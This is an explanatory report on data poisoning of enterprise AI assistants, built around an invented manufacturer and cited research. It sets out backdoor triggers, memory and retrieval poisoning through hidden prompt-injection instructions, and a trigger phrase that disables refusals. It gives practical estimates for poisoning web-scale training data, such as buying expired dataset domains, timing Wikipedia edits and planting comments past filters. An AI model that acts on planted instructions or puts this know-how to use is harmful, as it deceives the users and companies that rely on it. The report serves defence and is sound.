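# Data poisoning of enterprise AI systems and how it differs from intrusion, prompt injection and supply-chain compromise

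## How data reaches an enterprise AI system, and what counts as poisoning it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an AI system learns from or looks up, to change how the system behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers sent misleading network traffic to a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Two years later, another group poisoned a spam filter.

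Those systems had one task and one main stream of data. A company that installs an AI assistant today usually relies on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce its own. Data reaches the assistant by several routes. Different people can add data through each route, and where a false statement ends up depends on the route it took.

### One company's assistant

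Brackwater Pumps is an invented manufacturer that buys castings, seals and motors from about 400 suppliers. Its buyers use an AI assistant to check whether a supplier is approved for pressure parts, look up payment terms, and draft purchase orders for a person to approve. Brackwater bought access to the assistant's underlying model from an AI developer, trained it further on old helpdesk tickets, connected it to a searchable store of policies and supplier records, and switched on a memory feature.

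The oldest data in the assistant comes from pretraining, the model's first and by far its largest training run. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right fragment more likely. By one estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers therefore scrape text from many public sources, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into the training data. The people whom developers recruit to write example answers or rank the model's replies can try to do the same in later rounds of training. Brackwater sees none of this data. What the model learned from it is stored in the weights, and no file on Brackwater's servers contains it.

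The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Brackwater uses closed tickets from its purchasing helpdesk, each with a question and the answer a clerk gave. The training program compares the model's predicted reply with the clerk's and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to the clerk's wording. Many of the questions came from outside the company, because the helpdesk software turns suppliers' emails into tickets. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats any public-facing application that accepts text, including email, as a possible way in for malicious prompts. False training examples can arrive the same way.

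A supplier who emails the helpdesk controls only half of the resulting example, though. The closest match in the research literature is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can write training samples but cannot choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this more realistic than an attack with full control, but say it typically takes more poisoned samples. A contractor who cleans the tickets for Brackwater could alter both halves. Here too, the effect is in the weights. Somebody could still inspect the tickets on the server, but deleting a bad ticket after training does not change the weights.

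Brackwater's assistant gets policies and supplier records through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a buyer asks a question, a search program looks through a store of documents for passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. The model answers from those passages, and its weights do not change. Purchasing staff can write to the store, as can anyone with edit rights on the shared folders it indexes, and suppliers maintain their own addresses, certificates and bank details through a web portal. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* notes that an attacker can get planted text into such a store by breaking in or by abusing the ordinary process that collects documents. A false certificate number on a supplier's portal page is stored as text, so an employee who finds it can delete it.

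Memory, the notes that modern assistants keep between sessions, is the smallest store and perhaps the least familiar. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) lists its contents as a user's preferences, details of past projects and key contacts, and standing instructions, such as always to cite sources. A Brackwater buyer might tell the assistant once that a certain foundry is the usual choice for castings and find months later that it still puts that foundry first.

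The buyer writes to memory by talking to the assistant, and outsiders can write to it through the buyer. Microsoft describes three ways: a link that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, hidden text in a document or email that the assistant processes, and a prompt that somebody persuades the user to paste. The result is again stored text, but MITRE's *Memory* describes the store as a user-specific database, so a colleague may get a different answer to the same question.

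### Five overlapping terms

Conventional intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to a computer system through a software flaw, stolen credentials or malware. NIST's glossary entry for *intrusion* also includes failed attempts. It lists a looser definition as well, which covers any attempt to compromise the integrity of a resource. Under that definition, all poisoning would be intrusion, even if the poisoner never broke into a system.

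Data poisoning can take three forms at a company like Brackwater. Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples used to set a model's weights, in pretraining or fine-tuning. Retrieval poisoning plants or alters documents that the system looks up when it answers. Memory poisoning plants false facts or instructions in the notes the assistant keeps between sessions.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the assistant and indirect when it arrives inside content the model reads, such as a supplier's PDF. Vassilev and colleagues explain that both kinds work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

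In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches an organisation through a component the organisation obtained from someone else, such as a software package or a model file. In machine learning, these components include pretrained models and datasets, as *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* points out. That document is part of a ranked list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation.

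Model poisoning means tampering directly with a model's weights. An attacker might publish a free model with a hidden flaw and wait for companies to download it. The model can be compromised even if every training example those companies add is sound.

A single act can fall under several of these headings. Someone who steals a buyer's password and changes the bank details in a supplier record has committed an intrusion and then retrieval poisoning. If they also add a command for the assistant to the record, they have committed indirect prompt injection as well. Specialists disagree about which label is the fundamental one.

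### What the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by what the attacker can control. They name four capabilities, and each permits particular attacks.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks it permits | At Brackwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training samples | Data poisoning | A supplier's emails become helpdesk tickets and then training examples |
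| Resource control | Modify documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in at run time | Indirect prompt injection | A supplier edits its page on the portal |
| Model control | Modify the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service or openly available weights | Model poisoning; fine-tuning that strips out a model's refusals | Somebody offers Brackwater a doctored model to download |
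| Query access | Submit questions and see the replies | Direct prompt injection; extraction of the assistant's hidden instructions or of details of the model | A temporary worker with a login types hostile prompts |

One person may hold more than one capability. A Brackwater supplier with no login to the assistant can still influence its training data by email and its run-time resources through the portal. But without query access, the supplier cannot test whether its planted text changes the assistant's answers. It would have to test the text on another model and hope that the result carries over. Researchers commonly do this in experiments, crafting poisoned samples against a stand-in model and then using them on the real target.

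The taxonomy also separates what attackers control from what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user could find out. Brackwater's supplier is close to the black-box end, but it has received hundreds of answers from the helpdesk, so it may well know how they are phrased, which a stranger on the web would not.

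### How far the word reaches

In NIST's terminology, as Vassilev and colleagues set it out, a poisoning attack interferes with a model during its training stage, and data poisoning is the kind in which the attacker controls part of the training data. A forged price list in Brackwater's document store falls outside that definition. Vassilev and colleagues classify "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a retrieval store to obtain chosen answers to chosen questions, as indirect prompt injection, even though a forged price list need not contain any instruction.

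Some industry writers limit the term to training data, as Krantz and Jonker do in *What is data poisoning?*, an explainer for IBM. *Data poisoning*, a page from the security vendor Vectra AI, uses it more broadly for whatever a model "learns from or retrieves". The page divides this into pretraining data, fine-tuning data, retrieval indexes, and the tools and memory that supply context to AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as writing text. In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), Chris Cochran of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, prefers the term "context poisoning" and applies it more broadly still, to any point where a model encounters data, including conversations between agents.

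The reference lists fall in between. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers pretraining data, fine-tuning data and "embedding" data, meaning text that software has converted into lists of numbers, which many retrieval systems search. It therefore covers part of retrieval but doesn't mention memory. OWASP (2026) has since replaced that edition, drawing on thousands of recorded incidents as well as expert opinion. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new list still has one category for data and model poisoning and another for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. MITRE separates retrieval from memory. Its *RAG Poisoning* covers malicious content, whether false information or hidden instructions, in the documents that a retrieval system indexes, while its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers memory.

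The broad usage suits a company because a false answer about a supplier causes a Brackwater buyer the same problem whether the falsehood came from a ticket or from the portal. But it groups together problems that need different repairs, since an employee can correct a stored document in a minute and cannot correct a sentence in a model's weights. A vendor who sells Brackwater protection against data poisoning in NIST's narrower sense has promised nothing about the supplier records, which are the easiest thing for a supplier to change. Anyone who compares two estimates of how often poisoning occurs needs to know which definition each estimate uses.

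### What the attacker wants

Attackers also differ in the damage they want to cause. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. Most of their examples involve older classifiers, but the distinction also applies to assistants.

Availability poisoning aims to degrade a model's performance in general. The 2008 attack on the spam filter used training examples of spam that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and blocked so many legitimate messages that a user might give up on it. At Brackwater, the equivalent would be a flood of nonsensical tickets that made the fine-tuned assistant useless for everyone. Such an attack is comparatively easy to notice because the usual performance measures fall sharply.

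A targeted attack causes errors in a few chosen cases and leaves the rest unaffected. The attacker might want the assistant to report that one supplier, Tolland Seals, has a valid pressure certificate when it does not. Overall accuracy would barely change, and a buyer who tested the assistant on fifty other suppliers would find nothing wrong. An attack on a whole subgroup falls between this and general degradation. A legal briefing on Mondaq for Nigerian technology businesses gives the example of a loan-scoring model that rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from certain regions while appearing to work normally.

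A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. BadNets (2017), the first published example of backdoor poisoning, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image with the patch. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. One published attack planted a phrase that switches off a model's refusals whenever a user includes it. At Brackwater, the trigger might be an odd reference code that makes the assistant recommend accepting any quotation containing it, whatever the price.

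An attacker needs more access for a backdoor than for the other two aims. For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the data the model later receives, because the attacker has to present the trigger. That requirement would stop many outsiders, but not a supplier, who can write to the helpdesk for a year and then put the trigger code on its own quotation.

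An attacker can also use stored text to try to cause a targeted error. MITRE notes that planted content may be written so that it always surfaces for one specific query. Users who ask about anything else never see it. From the outside this can look much like a backdoor, but the model's weights are unchanged and the cause is a document that someone could open and read.

### Poisoning and pollution

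Plenty of false data reaches company systems without any attacker. Gary McGraw, founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, says in CSO Online that the difference between poisoning and pollution is "simply intent". People who poison a dataset mean to mislead the machine learning system, whereas pollution is material that happens to be wrong. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, thinks pollution is the main problem in companies today. He describes organisations that draw on old shared folders, stale email archives, outdated manuals and superseded drafts, with data in 13 different places and no clean reference point.

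Suppose Brackwater's store holds the wrong bank account for Tolland Seals. This is pollution if Tolland changed banks in March and nobody updated the record, but poisoning if a fraudster put the wrong account there. The assistant drafts the same kind of order in both cases, and the record's wording may not reveal which it is. To find out, Brackwater would need provenance, a history of where the data came from and who changed it.

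The Mondaq briefing reserves "poisoning" for deliberate manipulation because the investigation, legal analysis and remedy differ from those for an honest mistake. After a mistake, Brackwater corrects the record and perhaps its updating procedure. After a fraud, it also has to look for other records the same person handled, and it may have a legal claim.

Not every definition of poisoning requires intent. OWASP's 2026 definition, as Vectra AI quotes it, covers "attacks and failures" caused by either an adversary or an "unsafe process", which would include much of what McGraw calls pollution. This broader definition is reasonable for a checklist of controls, since version histories and careful vetting of sources help against both deliberate and accidental corruption, but it is less useful for estimating how many attackers there are.

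Intent is also a matter of degree. A supplier that forges a certificate is plainly trying to deceive. A supplier that fills its portal page with true phrases likely to match a buyer's question is trying to influence the assistant. The page seems to fit MITRE's description of content written to be retrieved and to influence a user, but salespeople have always written brochures to influence buyers. Whether the page counts as poisoning depends on whether the supplier meant to mislead, and Brackwater may have no way of knowing.

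## Four views of what kind of threat poisoning is

Suppose Brackwater's assistant reports that Tolland Seals has a valid pressure certificate, and a buyer approves an order relying on that report. The certificate lapsed in January, but Tolland's page on the supplier portal lists a later expiry date. Brackwater has a security team that looks for intruders, a procurement office that vets suppliers, engineers who maintain the assistant, and a clerk who keeps the supplier records current. Which of them should have prevented the mistake depends on what kind of threat poisoning is.

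Some security specialists think poisoning is a distinct threat, which defences against intruders will miss. Others treat it as a supply-chain problem, as the same problem as prompt injection, or as currently less important than ordinary bad records. Few of them stick to one view, and the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier has made arguments for at least three.

### A threat of its own kind

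Most security tools look for traces of an intruder, such as known malware, a login from an unexpected place or a program that starts encrypting files. Poisoning may leave no such trace, a point that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT services company Conscia, makes about memory poisoning in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). An attacker can plant a false memory through an ordinary web page or email that the assistant reads, so there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account to find.

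The system also keeps working. CSO Online points out that the answer sounds reasonable and the task finishes normally, so people may not notice the damage until much later. Even then, the cause may be hard to identify. Chris Cochran compares the victim to someone who gets an upset stomach after an all-you-can-eat buffet and cannot tell which dish caused it.

Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan develop the argument furthest, in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). The OODA loop is a US Air Force colonel's account of how fighter pilots make decisions by repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An AI agent follows a similar loop. Brackwater's assistant observes when it retrieves Tolland's record, and its weights supply the orientation, the background against which it interprets the record. An enemy can corrupt the assistant's observations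 by writing the record, whereas corrupting a pilot's meant deceiving a radar set. Raghavan and Schneier add that agents have to read untrusted sources to be useful, so a company can't shut its adversaries out without giving up much of what it bought the agent for.

This makes detection unusually hard. Security software generally relies on hostile code looking different from legitimate code. A poisoned record is in plain English like the others, and the assistant processes it as its designers intended. The attack, in Raghavan and Schneier's words, "is indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation". An attacker who has poisoned training data can also wait years before exploiting it, while the corruption remains in the model's weights.

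They also ask how anyone could "checksum a thought". A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Brackwater could use one to show that nobody had altered Tolland's page since Tolland saved it, but the checksum would still match if Tolland had typed a false date.

*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a case that involved no break-in. A reporter published a web page with an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within about a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Some replies mentioned that the page might be a joke. After the reporter added a line saying the page was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

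Despite Schneier's title, this was probably retrieval poisoning. Developers do not normally retrain and release a model within a day, and editing the page would hardly have changed the answers so soon if the text had been in the model's weights. The episode is good evidence that an outsider with a website can change what a chatbot reports. It does little to show that poison lasts for years, since the reporter could presumably have stopped the false answers by deleting the page.

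Attackers may not need much skill to target training data. CSO Online's *The democratization of AI data poisoning and how to protect your organization* (2026) describes a Reddit forum that encourages people to post made-up facts to influence AI models. The article argues that companies concentrate on privacy and access control, which do little to protect a model learning from manipulated data.

Some of this applies equally to ordinary fraud. A swindler who sends Brackwater a false invoice needs no malware or stolen password, and the accounts department follows its normal procedure when it pays. Training-data poisoning has no such close parallel, because a company can cancel a false invoice once it discovers it, but must still repair the model after discovering a poisoned training example.

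### A supply-chain problem

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), Lai and Spring, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue that AI is simply a type of software and complain that discussions of it "often swirl with mysticism." They conclude that AI makers should plan for security from the start, as the makers of any software should. CISA's main page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, takes the same approach to red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. The page promotes guidance on fitting AI red teaming into established methods of software evaluation.

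Vassilev and colleagues likewise reason that because AI is software, it inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, such as reliance on other people's code. It also has dependencies that ordinary software lacks, including the collection and scoring of data and the use of models trained by others. CISA and its partners extended the idea to data in 2025 with guidance that, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* (2026), describes data as a critical component of the AI supply chain at every stage of a system's life.

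Vassilev and colleagues give an example of protecting training data with a control that software distributors have long used for downloads. Some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses and leave developers to download the pages. An attacker can buy one of the listed domains and replace the page with something malicious. To guard against this, the publisher can release the list with a cryptographic hash of each page, which is a kind of checksum that is extremely hard to forge. The developer computes the hash of each downloaded page and discards any page that does not match.

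Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for IBM's X-Force security group, describes in CSO Online an attack that hashes would not stop. If attackers know that a developer copies Wikipedia every other week, they only have to insert false text shortly before the copy. The developer then receives exactly what Wikipedia contained that day, and the hash matches. Fussell advises treating the model as an untrusted resource and preparing the surrounding systems for a breach. Vassilev and colleagues likewise suggest designing applications so that bad output from a model can do less harm.

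Brackwater could follow that advice by having someone check a certificate before the assistant's draft order goes out. Tolland supplies Brackwater with both seals and data about them. Procurement staff inspect the seals on arrival, but nobody inspects the page containing the data. On the supply-chain view, Brackwater should inspect that page as it would any other delivery.

Schneier has also argued this side. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) lists both prompt injection and the 2020 SolarWinds attack among its examples of integrity failures. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers slipped malicious code into software that went to 18,000 customers. The essay ends by claiming that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist. One is the digital signature, which shows who issued a piece of data and whether anyone has changed it since.

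The essay defines integrity partly as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation, which a signature helps to provide. But Tolland is authorised to edit its own page. The essay also recommends checking data from one source against another, which would serve Brackwater better here. A clerk or a program could compare the date on the portal with the one in the certifying body's register.

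Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that existing controls are enough either. They say that finding poisoned samples in a large body of training data may be very difficult, and that hidden flaws in models require new methods of detection. Proposed methods include searching a model's internal workings for signs of a backdoor and watching for triggers while the model is in use. The more careful proponents of the supply-chain view therefore hold that known controls apply to much of the problem, but that researchers still have to develop methods for the rest.

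### One problem with prompt injection

Cochran prefers the term "context poisoning" because of how companies use AI. Many put agents on top of someone else's model rather than building one from scratch, and let them search internal documents, make recommendations and, increasingly, act. His term therefore covers every place where such an agent takes in text. He is especially concerned about agents that communicate with one another, because an agent that reads something "might actually take action".

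Raghavan and Schneier give a technical argument for so broad a term in the same essay that presents poisoning as new. They credit it to Simon Willison, the programmer who identified prompt injection as a class of attack in 2022. Instructions and data share one channel, and nothing in it marks which tokens have authority. A developer can put special markers around untrusted text, but an attacker can write the same markers. Tolland's false date and a command to approve Tolland would therefore reach the model in the same way, and the model cannot reliably distinguish a fact from an order.

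The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes ConfusedPilot, an attack researchers developed against retrieval systems. It exploits the fact that retrieved text can sometimes act as a prompt. Anyone who can add to the documents a system might consult can therefore influence its answers without typing a question into it.

Attackers sometimes poison a system through prompt injection. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (2026) describes a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on an industry blog. The button contains a hidden instruction to remember a certain company as the best provider of cloud infrastructure. Six weeks later she asks for a comparison of providers, and the assistant recommends that company. The injected instruction poisoned the assistant's memory, so a defence that blocked the instruction would also have prevented the poisoning.

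Kasabji would still distinguish prompt injection from false memories because their effects last for different lengths of time. An injection's effect typically disappears when the conversation ends, he tells IT Pro, but a false memory can influence a conversation weeks later in which the attacker has no part. He says testing an assistant in one sitting therefore reveals very little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory. This is a practical reason to test for the two separately, even if the underlying flaw is the same.

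Govind Rammurthy, chief executive of the security company eScan, raises a different objection. In *The danger of too many alerts* (2026), he uses "context poisoning" for a tactic that Cochran does not mention. The attacker sets off hundreds of false security alerts over days or weeks, until staff stop responding, and then launches the real attack. Rammurthy thinks that well-designed systems can already prevent an instruction in an email from overriding their core directives. False alerts are harder to stop because they contain no instruction, and the detection system is correctly reporting suspicious activity that the attacker has staged.

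Raghavan and Schneier are much less confident about those safeguards and write that prompt injection may be unsolvable in today's models. But Rammurthy's distinction does not depend on who is right, because even a perfect filter for instructions would let through Tolland's false date, which isn't an instruction.

### A smaller problem than bad records

Rob T. Lee accepts that poisoning can happen but doubts that most companies should worry about it first. He tells CSO Online that he keeps seeing organisations struggle to decide which data sources to use, which are the most reliable and how to keep them current. Most examples of malicious poisoning, by contrast, remain proofs of concept. Darren Williams, founder of the security company BlackFog, sees AI as a reason to return to the fundamentals of security, with more emphasis on protecting data and less on devices.

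Arithmetic supports Lee's view. If one in twenty of Brackwater's 400 supplier records is out of date, the assistant has 20 wrong records to draw on before any attack. A fraudster who changes one more brings the total to 21. Tidying the records would also make the fraud easier to spot, because a fourth bank account for Tolland will not look strange if the company already has three on file and doesn't know which is current.

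Pollution can do lasting harm as well. In an experiment described in the February article in CSO Online, researchers at Purdue University, Texas A&M University and the University of Texas at Austin found that models lost capability as they took in junk content, and that adding clean data later did not fully reverse the decline. Gary McGraw's main long-term fear is what he calls recursive pollution, in which errors in one model's published output enter the training data of later models and grow worse with each round.

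This view also fits the broader definition of integrity in Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* (2025), which requires data to be correct from collection to deletion. A system that fails to guarantee accuracy has suffered an integrity breach even if nobody tampered with anything. By that standard, Brackwater's 20 stale records are already a security problem.

However, counting wrong records understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can choose which records to corrupt. Many of the errors in stale records will be old phone numbers that waste ten minutes of a buyer's time, whereas a fraudster can change the bank details of whichever supplier is owed the most. That one record might cost Brackwater more than the other 20 together. Lee's argument is therefore a good guide to what a company should fix first, but a weaker one to how much it could lose.

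### How far the views are compatible

The specialists disagree less than they seem to, because they are often answering different questions. Kasabji describes what a defender can see, Fussell where the corrupted material comes from, Cochran where it reaches the model, and Lee what a company should repair first. They could all be right about Tolland's page. It set off no alarm, came from a supplier and reached the model as retrieved text, and a routine check of expiry dates would have caught it.

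Their advice overlaps too. Fussell calls poisoning a supply-chain problem as well as a model problem. The February article in CSO Online warns that poisoning has become easy, but it recommends measures familiar to any systems administrator: keeping a trusted copy of the model, restoring it perhaps once a week, and watching for sudden bursts of similar submissions. *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), combines access controls and tamper-proof logs with audits of the training data and the finished model. A company could do all of this without deciding which view is correct.

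### Where they disagree

The views conflict where they imply that different defences will work, or that the danger is larger or smaller. For example, the specialists put different weight on break-ins, though none of them thinks an attacker always needs one. Kasabji stresses attacks that don't require a break-in, while Fussell describes both an outsider who edits Wikipedia and an intruder inside a company who makes small changes to its training process.

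Richard Werner of the security company TrendAI tells IT Pro that memory poisoning generally requires access to, or influence over, a source that the agent trusts. The difference between access and influence matters because multi-factor authentication, which Werner recommends, helps against a thief with a buyer's password but does nothing about Tolland, which has influence because Brackwater gave it a login.

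They also differ over how much poison an attacker needs and how long the effect lasts. IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) reports that a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents could create a backdoor in models of every size tested. If attackers instead had to corrupt a fixed share of the training data, most outsiders could not poison the largest models. Raghavan and Schneier say that fine-tuning leaves backdoors in place, while the February article in CSO Online relies on restoring a trusted copy, which works only if someone made the copy before the poisoning.

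The comparisons with supply-chain compromise and prompt injection are in dispute. An ExecutiveGov article makes both, describing data as part of the supply chain and listing prompt injection among the ways to corrupt it. A fair test of either comparison is whether the same defence works against both threats. If the checks that catch a tampered software package also catch poisoned data, it makes sense for the same team to handle both. If a defence against hidden commands also stops false facts, Cochran is right to group them. The answer may depend on how the poisoned data got in, since a hash can show that a dataset was altered in transit but not that it was false from the start.

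Schneier has expressed different views of ordinary security controls. In August 2025 he wrote that the tools for integrity already existed, but in October he and Raghavan questioned whether the architecture of today's AI permits integrity at all. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the tools are good at keeping bad data out but poor at finding it once it is in. Vectra AI takes roughly that position, advising security teams to concentrate more on who can write to the data than on the poison itself. Werner's list of controls, which includes change control and giving each user the least access they need, is also mostly about keeping bad data out.

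Finally, sources disagree about whether poisoning happens outside the laboratory. Fussell agrees with Lee that the concern is stronger in academic studies than in public reports of incidents, and Kasabji says that researchers have so far done most of the memory poisoning. Vectra AI found no figure for how often poisoning occurs in any survey or analyst's report it checked. But Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike tells CSO Online that his company has caught data poisoning in the wild. His example is a malicious script with a line addressed to any AI an analyst might ask to examine it, saying there was nothing to see. In NIST's terms that is indirect prompt injection, and it counts as poisoning only under a definition as broad as Cochran's.

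The same difficulty affects Microsoft's count, cited by Search Engine Journal, of more than 50 attempts by 31 companies in 60 days to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Real businesses made these attempts, but they used hidden instructions, and an attempt does not prove that anyone received a bad recommendation. Lee and Meyers may therefore disagree less about what happened than about what to call it. A shortage of confirmed cases does not settle the matter either, since one would expect it if poisoning were rare, but also if it were common and seldom detected.

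## Does an attacker have to break in to corrupt training data?

Brackwater's model learned most of what it knows from web pages that the developer scraped long before Brackwater became a customer. Many researchers who studied the poisoning of such data assumed that an attacker could change some of it, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could make those changes. They assumed an attacker with little money or skill, no inside help, and no information beyond what a dataset's publishers had released. They excluded hacking because a break-in could only have made the attack easier.

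### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The first route they studied was buying web domains that a dataset still lists. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images used to train image models, gives only a web address and a caption for each image, because storage is expensive and the images often belong to other people. A domain on the list can go on sale if its owner stops paying for it.

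Carlini and colleagues found that 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. They could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60 a year by buying the domains with the most images per dollar. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such old datasets, they bought a few expired domains from each of ten and logged the requests, answering every one with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

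Their other route was the one that Patrick Fussell described, a false edit to Wikipedia just before the site is copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, so the timing matters. The English Wikipedia made its copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when a given article's turn would come:

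expected time = start of this run + (time the article was copied last run − start of last run)

The estimate was usually right to within about half an hour, and about a third of corrections to Wikipedia took more than an hour to arrive. From this, Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have put false text into 6.5% of English articles in a copy of Wikipedia, and a median of 8.2% for the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and they expected limits on rapid editing and bans on suspicious addresses to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

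Both routes were open to anyone in 2023, but there was little sign that anyone had used the first. The researchers looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. Hashes have since been published for the pictures in six of the datasets.

### The odds for a web comment

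Wikipedia is also a small target. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To reach the Common Crawl text, an attacker would need to write on other people's sites, and many of those sites let readers comment.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a web page ends with the comment in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before:

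P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 archived pages and found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments on archived pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through a program that reduces a web page to plain text. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

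The last stage used the filters behind Dolma 3. Of the pages that reached it, 28.8% passed simple rules about length, repetition and the like. Of those, 40.4% passed tests for English, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a program that scores writing quality. About 5.5% of pages therefore passed all three filters. The share that made it through every stage is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

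To get *n* poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker has to try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the chance that a page is included. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 250 documents for a backdoor. If *p* is 0.13%, the attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

This is less work than it sounds, because only 3.4% of those pages have somewhere to leave a comment, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. Needing an account is more of an obstacle. Graf and colleagues separately counted 372,883 pages with comment systems and found that 84,429 of them, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker who used only those would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to find the same number of places to post, though a program could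 search and post automatically. The researchers also set up their own copy of WordPress, the most common platform, with its standard settings, and all three automated methods they tried could post without logging in.

The estimate probably overstates the attacker's chances in some ways. An archived page does not show whether a moderator or spam filter would have removed the comment. The calculation also uses pages that the crawler had already visited, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment is posted. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 pages with a comment of under 40 words may well have less effect. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and tested one public set of filters, and a commercial developer may filter more strictly or more loosely.

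Still, the figures help address a criticism made a year earlier. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, objected that studies of poisoning often assume access to the data without justifying it. They pointed out that the developers of Meta's Llama models clean their web text thoroughly before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, cleaning did remove more than 94% of the pages that still contained a planted comment. But it removed pages with genuine comments at nearly the same rate, letting through 7.2% of those and 5.5% of the poisoned ones. The filters remove most poisoned pages because they remove most web pages, without detecting the poison.

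The researchers had an AI model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive. This may be because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of one.

Advertisements failed as a route for getting text into training data, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites at once. A simple crawler stores each page with an empty advertising slot, which a reader's browser fills later. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platforms' own software,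 not from advertisers.

### Site owners who poison on purpose

Website owners can feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers without breaking in, because the crawlers request pages from public sites and the owners choose what to send. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks site owners to do this. Its organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They supply an almost endless stream of faulty material for owners to pass on, much of it code with logic errors.

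Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested what would happen to this material on its way to a model. They collected 2,000 responses from the project's feed in August 2026, and three of the researchers read a sample of 322, looking for invented facts, misused or nonexistent programming functions, and broken logic. Of the 164 code samples, 109 (66.5%) had at least one of these defects. One program had two branches swapped, so it saved a blank whenever it had data to save.

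The researchers then put the feed's code through the filters that prepared the training data for StarCoder2, an open model that writes code. It passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. After filtering, 65.2% of the audited code was still defective, almost the same share as before. The filters check whether code is properly formed, but they do not run it or check that it works as intended.

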